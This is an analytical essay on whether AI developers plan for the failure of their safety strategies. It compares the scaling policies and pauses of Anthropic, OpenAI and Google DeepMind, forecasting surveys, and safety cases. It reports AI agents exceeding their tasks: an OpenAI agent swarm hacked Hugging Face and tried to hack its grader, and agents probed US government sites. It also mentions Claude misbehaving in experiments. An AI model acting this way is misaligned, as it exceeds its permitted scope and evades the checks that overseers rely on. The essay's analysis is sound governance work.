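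The 2028 paper leaves out Claude's misbehaviour and the dangers of AI companies, though Amodei had described both only four months earlier in an essay to which the paper refers readers. Anthropic had therefore already thought of these dangers. Their omission from a paper for policymakers suggests tailoring to an audience more than wishful thinking. Wishful thinking could still explain why Anthropic's other accounts of failure are so short and seldom blame the company.

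Anthropic could have included the missing future in the same kind of paper by giving its first future a bad ending as well as a good one. CFG, a European think tank, gives each of its five AI scenarios several possible endings.

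## What developers plan to do if their strategy fails

Developers' scenario papers discuss failure in little detail, which leaves open whether the developers have planned for it. A company could have strict rules for stopping and still publish only optimistic scenarios. Conversely, Anthropic's *Core views* describes a world in which the company's safety work fails, but does not specify when it would stop.

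A real plan for failure needs a stated trigger, a stated action, someone with the authority to take it, and losses that the company has accepted in advance. The last of these is easy to overlook. If a company has not decided beforehand that it can bear the losses from stopping, its managers will have to decide when a rival is close, investors are waiting and the new model is nearly finished.

If a developer has a plan for the failure of its strategy, it is most likely to appear in the developer's scaling policy or frontier safety framework. This document describes the safeguards the developer will add as its models become more capable. Several governments now require developers to publish one.

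### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had anything similar. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The first version of the policy committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

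On paper, the 2023 policy had all four parts, but its promise was least clear for the models most likely to require it. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

In a post explaining the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the hopes it had at the start. It hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It also hoped evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade companies and governments that the danger was real, and that governments would be helping by the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one company.

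The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built filters against chemical and biological weapons content and activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. The other two hopes failed. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such trials end. Governments prioritized competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND that calls the top level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

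On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress. It also adds risk reports every three to six months, some of which outside experts will review. *TIME* reported that Anthropic had kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because this promise depends on what the leaders believe, only they can tell when it applies.

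Anthropic planned for only some of the ways its strategy could fail. The October 2024 version of the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause did not cover inconclusive tests or an uninterested government, which are the failures Anthropic went on to report. The company had recognised that it might need governments' help at the higher levels, but it set no deadline for that help and did not say what it would do if none came. A premortem in 2023 might well have turned up both problems, since inconclusive tests and slow legislatures are not unusual.

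Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and rewrote the policy instead. It could also have kept its promise and stopped when required.

### Whether a lone pause achieves anything

Anthropic argues against that third option on the grounds that a pause by one company might do harm. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes a company statement that if a single developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind.

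The argument works better for some dangers than for others. If the harm will come from whichever company first builds a certain kind of system, one company's pause may only change which company that is. But a developer's own models can also do harm directly. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. If OpenAI had paused work on that model beforehand, the break-in would not have happened, regardless of what OpenAI's competitors were doing.

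Every developer can also make this argument about every other developer, at any level of danger, so all of them could continue even when all would prefer to stop. One solution is for a developer to promise to stop if named competitors verifiably stop too. The developer would lose nothing if the others refused, and their refusal would be informative.

Critics have mostly focused on the broken promise. The commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them dated between February and July 2026. Many of the changes may be sensible, but rules that a company can rewrite every few weeks don't constrain it very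 much.

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February revision. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree more about the company's inconsistency than about what it should do. The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the February decision was right. Such criticism may also discourage companies from promising to pause, because a company that never makes the promise cannot be accused of breaking it.

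### OpenAI's plans and pauses

OpenAI has had a provision for one kind of failure since 2018, when it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested doing this when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The provision does not cover the possibility that OpenAI builds AGI first and cannot control it.

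In July 2023 OpenAI set up a programme called Superalignment to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that point. In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that success was not guaranteed but did not explain what it would do in 2027 if the problem was still unsolved.

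Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* later reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. If both accounts are right, Superalignment failed because of OpenAI's own priorities. Developers rarely include that cause of failure in the futures they publish.

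OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes much closer to a real provision, because it specifies when the company must halt development and who decides. It covers models' ability to help make biological and chemical weapons, to hack, and to improve AI itself. Each ability has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. When a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the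 change and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It sets aside no money or time for a halt.

These plans had their first real test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20 percent.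 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model's hacking ability was Critical.

OpenAI made real sacrifices by pausing some of its work, and that is better evidence of planning than anything it had written down. But it is hard to say whether it followed its own framework, which calls for a halt. A selective pause is consistent with the framework only if the new controls already counted as the specified safeguards. It is also unclear how much the threshold contributed to the decision, because OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in as its other reason and had started restricting its research systems immediately after that incident, before the Astra results came in.

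Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which it had imagined in 2023. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in February as it approached the policy's higher levels. Both companies had described the dangerous abilities years ahead but left the matching safeguards largely unspecified, so they still had much of the planning to do when the models arrived.

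It is also somewhat unclear who at OpenAI would do the assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks, which the company disputes.

In late September, after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites, OpenAI paused training again. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Outsiders cannot check whether this condition has been met, because it depends on the company's own confidence.

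Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more general proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that adequate safeguards are in place. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They suggest perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

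One advantage of perplexity is that developers can calculate it before anyone argues about what a model might do. But two models with the same score could differ greatly in how reliably they follow instructions, so developers can at most use it to decide when to look for other evidence. Altman and Brockman seem to recognise this, since they say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. However, OpenAI paused alone in September, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

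### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah and colleagues list the assumptions behind their 2025 research plan for Google DeepMind, which makes it easier to see how the plan could fail. They assume that today's methods of building AI will remain the main ones for now, that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, and that AI may speed up its own development. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI will not suddenly become much more capable without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort.

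The plan depends most on continuity, the assumption that AI abilities will improve without large, sudden jumps. If that holds, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of models, correct those methods before the next, and leave the problem of far more capable systems for later. If it doesn't, a method might fail for the first time on a system too capable for anyone to correct. A large unexplained jump in ability would therefore be a natural trigger for a pause, but Shah and colleagues do not call for one.

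Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has more definite triggers, called critical capability levels. In the first version, from May 2024, the company said that if a model was about to reach one before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other measures to keep the model from reaching that level without safeguards. In the second, from February 2025, the company warned that some safeguards have little value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. The third, from September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended safety reviews to some uses inside the company.

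Google DeepMind had written the condition that Anthropic invoked in February 2026 into its framework a year earlier, so readers knew about it in advance. But a commitment to safeguards is weaker when it depends on what rivals do, and the framework does not specify which rivals count or how closely their safeguards must match Google DeepMind's.

### Amodei's change of course

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for reversing his January view that slowing AI was untenable. The first is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

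Amodei also explains why he rejected a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason for his change of position since 2023, but not since January, because the misbehaviour by Claude in experiments that he described that month already gave researchers plenty to study. The acceleration and the incident must have changed his mind, though he had not named either as a trigger beforehand.

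The new plan depends on several conditions:

- Independent evaluators working inside each company must be able to tell whether it keeps its commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries must agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- Democratic governments must try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and somebody must be able to verify it.
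- Researchers must make good use of the time gained.

Anthropic has committed to the first of Amodei's three steps on its own. The second and third depend on governments, and Anthropic reported in February that its hope for government help, among others, had been disappointed. Prospects have improved somewhat because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. But Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. None of the three steps covers what to do if governments refuse. OpenAI has gone a little further by promising to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

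Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that his basic strategy has not changed. He still believes that a careful company can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the plainest statement by the head of a leading developer of what he would do if his strategy's central assumption proved false. However, stopping depends on people changing beliefs they have strong reasons to keep, and he does not say what evidence would change them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this assumption without arguing for it, and that he has to assert it because nothing else would justify building the technology to set a good example.

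Anthropic has backed the essay with some unilateral steps. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It has also moved more than 100 staff to safety work, and Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). But the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the steps to cost much, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

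These steps are evidence against the view that unilateral restraint is pointless. In August, after OpenAI paused for two weeks, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By 2 September, Anthropic had revealed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies may have been reacting to the same incidents, but one developer's brief pause can be followed soon after by another's.

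In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. An agreed slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, but a leader that delays only its own model gives rivals time to catch up. Self-interest therefore explains the call for joint limits better than it explains the six-week delay.

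### The provisions compared

The table shows how each provision scores on the four parts. "Partly" means the company states something relevant but leaves out what an outsider needs to know.

| Provision | Trigger | Action | Authority | Cost accepted in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Yes, for lower levels | Yes, pause | Yes | Yes, finances kept ready |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Partly, leaders' judgement | Partly, delay | Yes | No |
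| OpenAI's 2018 promise | Partly | Yes, help the rival | No | Yes, giving up the race |
| Superalignment | No | No | No | Partly, computing power for research only |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes, halt | Yes | No |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Partly, no level set | Partly | No | Partly |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | Partly, hold or other measures | Partly | No |
| Amodei's "we would stop" | No | Yes, stop | Partly | No |
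| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, a new frontier model | Yes, wait | Partly | Yes, but small |

Some of these scores are debatable. Only the 2023 policy has all four parts, but it is no longer in force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes next, but OpenAI decided to revise it as soon as a model reached the level that would require a halt. Every person who clearly has the authority to order a halt works for the company or sits on its board, and the company can change the rules.

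### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. One of these areas, existential safety, includes companies' plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people, and no company received more than a D in it.

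The institute wants slower development and chose the reviewers, so the grades may be harsh. But that would not explain why they graded the leading companies so much lower on existential safety than overall. The existential safety grade also covers safety research and internal monitoring, so it only partly measures companies' plans. And the reviewers largely had to take published policies at face value. Anthropic's commitment to pause was still in force when they graded it, but Anthropic withdrew the commitment less than three months later.

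## Forecasts by AI company staff compared with those of outsiders

Unlike scenarios, forecasts allow two direct tests of whether developers are too hopeful. Researchers can ask company staff and people with no stake in the companies the same question and see whether the staff give more optimistic answers. Later, they can compare both sets of answers with what happened.

Arguments about AI often treat how fast the technology will improve, what it will do to the economy, and whether things will go well as one question. An engineer might expect models to outperform most scientists by 2028, expect this to add little to economic growth for another decade, and put the chance of a disaster at one in four. Forecasts of fast progress benefit developers most obviously, because they attract investors. But the claim that developers avoid imagining their own failure is about forecasts of whether things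 will go well, and there is much less evidence on those.

### The same questions for staff and economists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about the American economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid people for their time and gave prizes for well-argued answers, but not for accurate ones.

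The company staff were researchers and engineers picked at random from firms with the most computing power, the best models or the most funding. About 2,200 invitations produced the 27 usable responses, so the respondents may differ from their colleagues. Because the survey reports only group results, an engineer has little to gain by answering dishonestly, which makes it a better test of wishful thinking than of strategic misrepresentation.

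Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

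The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average. The company staff and policy researchers, whom Karger and colleagues mostly group together as "AI experts", gave it 16 percent. Forecasts of growth up to 2030 were also nearly identical: 2.5 percent a year for AI experts, economists and superforecasters, and 2.4 percent for the public.

The groups' forecasts differed more when they had to assume rapid progress and look further ahead. The table shows their median forecasts for 2050, except for growth, which is an annual average for 2045 to 2049.

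| If AI progress is rapid | AI experts | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment | 8% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 40% | 45% |
| Median household income | $95,000 | $100,000 |

The difference in growth is large. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 5.3 percent a year becomes 2.8 times as big, while one growing at 3.5 percent doubles. But AI experts also expected more unemployment and a poorer typical household than economists did. If the AI experts were simply hopeful about their own technology, they should have been more optimistic about jobs and incomes too.

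The table has no figures for company staff alone, because about half of the AI experts worked in policy. When explaining their productivity forecasts, company staff mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy researchers did, which isn't what one would expect from people promoting their product. Policy researchers were the most likely to mention an investment bubble.

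People in the same group also disagreed a lot. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for growth in the late 2040s ranged from 3.1 to 10 percent, a much wider range than the gap between the two groups' medians. Only 47 AI experts answered, so the true median for such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 7 percent, and the economists' could be anywhere from 3 to 4 percent. The survey therefore suggests that the groups differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

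Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree mainly about AI or about economics. They divided the spread of possible outcomes into the part explained by whether AI progress is rapid and the part that remains once that is known. For AI experts and economists together, whether progress is rapid explained less than 5 percent of the spread in growth for the late 2040s. This is partly because most participants thought rapid progress unlikely, and an unlikely event adds little to the spread unless its effects are enormous. But participants who imagined the same very capable AI still disagreed about its economic effects.

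### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the survey's authors work, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers every month, along with superforecasters and the public. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its AI experts forecast growth of 6 percent in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, while its economists forecast 4 percent and its superforecasters 3.4 percent.

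The panel's separate group of 51 computer scientists forecast 5.5 percent, close to the AI experts' figure, and expected even fewer people to be working in 2050 than the AI experts did. Some of them may have ties to AI companies, but their answers suggest that working on the technology affects forecasts at least as much as working for a company that sells it. Self-selection could also explain their answers, since people who expect a lot from computers are more likely to study them.

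One of the panel's earlier questions asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of the three levels of progress, at the end of 2030, as the best description of AI. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, and the Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the two are different. Someone who is sure that 23 percent of panellists will choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who thinks this only slightly more likely than not. The Institute then changed its description. Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that a future panel would choose each level most often. This fixes the problem, but the result still depends on experts' opinions in 2030.

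According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's best guess for the year was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Since the previous summer, both groups had raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, the superforecasters by more.

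### Who has been right about the speed of progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Some of its questions about AI have since been settled, including whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. A 50 percent guess would have scored 0.25, which is much better than either.

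Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This makes it less likely that their error on the single question was just bad luck. The panel also underestimated progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed, though on such a small set this meant solving only five problems.

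In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that the best model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, testers reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A company that expects faster AI progress than superforecasters do isn't necessarily biased. Superforecasters have good records and no commercial stake in AI, but they have underestimated AI progress. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, a summary of an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews, makes a similar point about three prominent forecasters, Ajeya Cotra, Peter Wildeford and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Their predictions were closer to the truth than the consensus was, and their errors were mostly underestimates. Choosing three forecasters after the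 results are known may favor lucky ones, but the panel and the tournament show the same tendency to underestimate without that problem.

Company leaders make bolder forecasts than their staff and have more to gain from them. The table lists seven dated predictions by Amodei and OpenAI's Altman.

| Prediction | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021: within five years, AI will read legal documents and give medical advice | Ability | Right |
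| Altman, June 2023: within about two years, people will no longer be talking about AI making things up | Reliability | Wrong |
| Amodei, August 2023: in two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Ability | Right |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce | Economy | Partly right for programming, too early elsewhere |
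| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Ability and use | Too early for most companies |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years | Economy | Undecided until 2030 |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that produce new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Ability | Right, at least in mathematics |

In seven well-known predictions, AI company leaders were better at forecasting what AI would be able to do than how quickly people would use it. For example, by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading developers, but in 2025 Amodei had predicted this would take only months. The seven predictions aren't a fair sample, and some are hard to get wrong because they use words such as "could" and "may". None came with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

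The leaders' economic forecasts also go well beyond those in the survey. The median AI expert expected unemployment of about 5 percent in 2030, or 7 percent if AI progress was rapid. Even with rapid progress, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that unemployment would exceed about 11 percent. Amodei's range starts at 10 percent. Researchers who want to know whether developers' public forecasts are biased should therefore compare chief executives with their own staff as well as with outsiders.

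Some outsiders now expect faster progress than many insiders do. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios and doesn't sell AI, brought its forecasts forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

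This revision is evidence that people can expect very fast progress without being paid by an AI company. But the group isn't wholly independent. It relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one developer, and outsiders depend heavily on developers for such information. The group also became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, so its reputation is at stake.

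### Do insiders mistake their own industry for the economy?

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argue that AI insiders extrapolate from their own sector to the whole economy, which would explain the insiders' forecasts without assuming bad faith. They compare this with Germany's 2022 debate about Russian gas. Germany was buying 55 percent of its gas from Russia, and many people argued that an embargo would crush its economy. Russia then cut off the gas itself. Moll and Georg Zachmann found that the damage was smaller than many experts had feared, as they discuss in a Brookings podcast (2023).

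The manager of a chemical plant may be right that the plant cannot run without gas, but someone who sees only the plant misses that other firms can switch fuels, households can turn down the heating, and customers can import the chemicals. In the same way, a programmer whose job changed completely in a year may expect hospitals and building sites to change just as fast. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the economist Charles Jones's version of this view, which is that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Many economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons, citing, as Ding did, how slowly earlier technologies spread.

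A paper by economists at Anthropic, the University of Virginia and the Bank of Canada shows how both sides could be reading the data correctly. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports their finding that the American AI sector is growing by about 2,000 percent a year, although little of this growth shows up in GDP statistics. A sector that makes up 0.01 percent of the economy and grows at that rate would make up about 0.2 percent after one year, which hardly anyone outside it would notice, and more than 4 percent after two. No sector can grow like this for long, and the disagreement is largely about when the growth will slow.

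One of several weaknesses in the gas comparison is that economists were divided in 2022, so the episode was not simply economists correcting industry. *The ‘Baqaee-Farhi approach’ and a gas embargo* (2022), a presentation to a workshop of Germany's council of economic advisers, criticised estimates that an embargo would cost only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of GDP. Germany's central bank and major research institutes had estimated losses roughly ten times as high.

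The German managers also had a motive for gloomy forecasts, since an embargo would have cut off their cheap gas. Self-interest could explain their mistake as easily as a narrow view could, and the same is true of AI developers. The computer scientists' answers fit Moll and Imas's explanation a little better, because many people outside the companies see the technology up close.

A more basic difference is that labour is a much larger part of the economy than gas. As a rough rule, a small change in an input changes output by the percentage change multiplied by the input's share of costs. If gas makes up 1 percent of costs, losing 30 percent of it reduces output by about 0.3 percent, or by several times that if substitutes are scarce. American workers receive about 55 percent of national income, so AI that had the same effect as adding 30 percent to the workforce would raise output by roughly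 16 percent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes the related point that "digital workers" could ease the main limit on growth in economists' models, the slow increase in human labour.

Insiders do not all think alike. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduces Imas as Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics, so one of the people warning about insiders' forecasts now works for a developer. Ferguson (2026), writing from a technology investor's perspective in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, thinks young technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits and economists have tunnel vision of their own.

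### Forecasts that things will go well

AI developers' forecasts of fast progress looked self-serving, but they have often proved right or too cautious. This record does not make developers' predictions that AI will turn out well equally credible. Forecasters can estimate future abilities by extending measured trends in computing power and test scores, but nobody has a comparable trend for whether people will stay in control. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety work, so developers' accuracy about speed would be a reason to worry if they had planned their safety research for a slower pace.

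Developers' predictions about fixing faults in their own systems have a worse record. Altman's prediction about models making things up was wrong. OpenAI's four-year Superalignment programme ended in its first year, and two of the four things Anthropic hoped its scaling policy would achieve did not happen. These cases are few, and some were goals more than forecasts, but they are more relevant than any prediction about test scores to whether developers imagine their own strategies failing.

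Surveys don't show that AI specialists are unusually hopeful about AI's overall effects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring 2026 panel, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public. Superforecasters, the most optimistic group, have a good forecasting record and no stake in AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is higher than either, although it covers a broader range of disasters.

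Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was not clearly related to how much long-term danger they saw, so the results so far don't favour either side. Estimates of very unlikely events also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In one survey on human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5 percent when people gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

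None of these surveys included a question about a developer's own strategy. A pessimist at Anthropic might expect disaster only if other companies win the race, but would still appear willing to face bad news in a survey of total risk. The Institute could ask its panel to assume that a named developer follows its published safety policy until 2030 and stays ahead of its rivals, and to estimate the probability that the developer still loses control of a model. If the developer's own staff gave much lower figures than equally well-informed people elsewhere, that would be the most direct evidence of bias yet. Some of the answers could be scored for accuracy by 2030.

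## Safety cases written by the developer

A developer that writes a safety case has to give its reasons for believing that a particular system is acceptably safe, whereas a forecaster can give a probability without explaining it. Readers of a safety case can therefore look for weak steps in the argument. But the developer usually also wants to release the system, so it starts from the conclusion it hopes to reach.

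Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and other industries adopted them later, often after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) explores how developers of the most capable AI models could use safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### Arguing that a model lacks the ability

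*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) outlines an argument for developers to use when they want to show that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it, that even without safeguards the model would not help attackers who use known methods, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

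To support the sub-claim about known methods, the developer lists risk models, which describe who might attack what, and how. For each risk model, it picks a proxy task, a harmless exercise that needs similar skills, then sets the test conditions and runs the tests. For example, if one risk model is an amateur trying to break into a hospital's network, the proxy task might be breaking into a practice network with similar flaws. The developer might give the AI standard hacking tools and 50 attempts. If the AI fails, the developer concludes that it would not help the amateur.

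Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the other sub-claim depends on monitoring after release. The developer argues that it would notice a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

Reviewers then look for defeaters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that the model has already helped someone break into a hospital. An undercutting challenge breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If the practice network was much harder to enter than a real hospital's, the model's failure to enter it is weak evidence for the claim, which may still be true. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, or record a residual doubt that somebody has to accept.

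### Where a wish can enter

In this kind of argument, a model's failure on a test counts as evidence that it is safe. But a model can fail because it lacks the ability or because its testers did not try hard enough, so a developer that hopes to find its model safe can get that result by putting less effort into testing.

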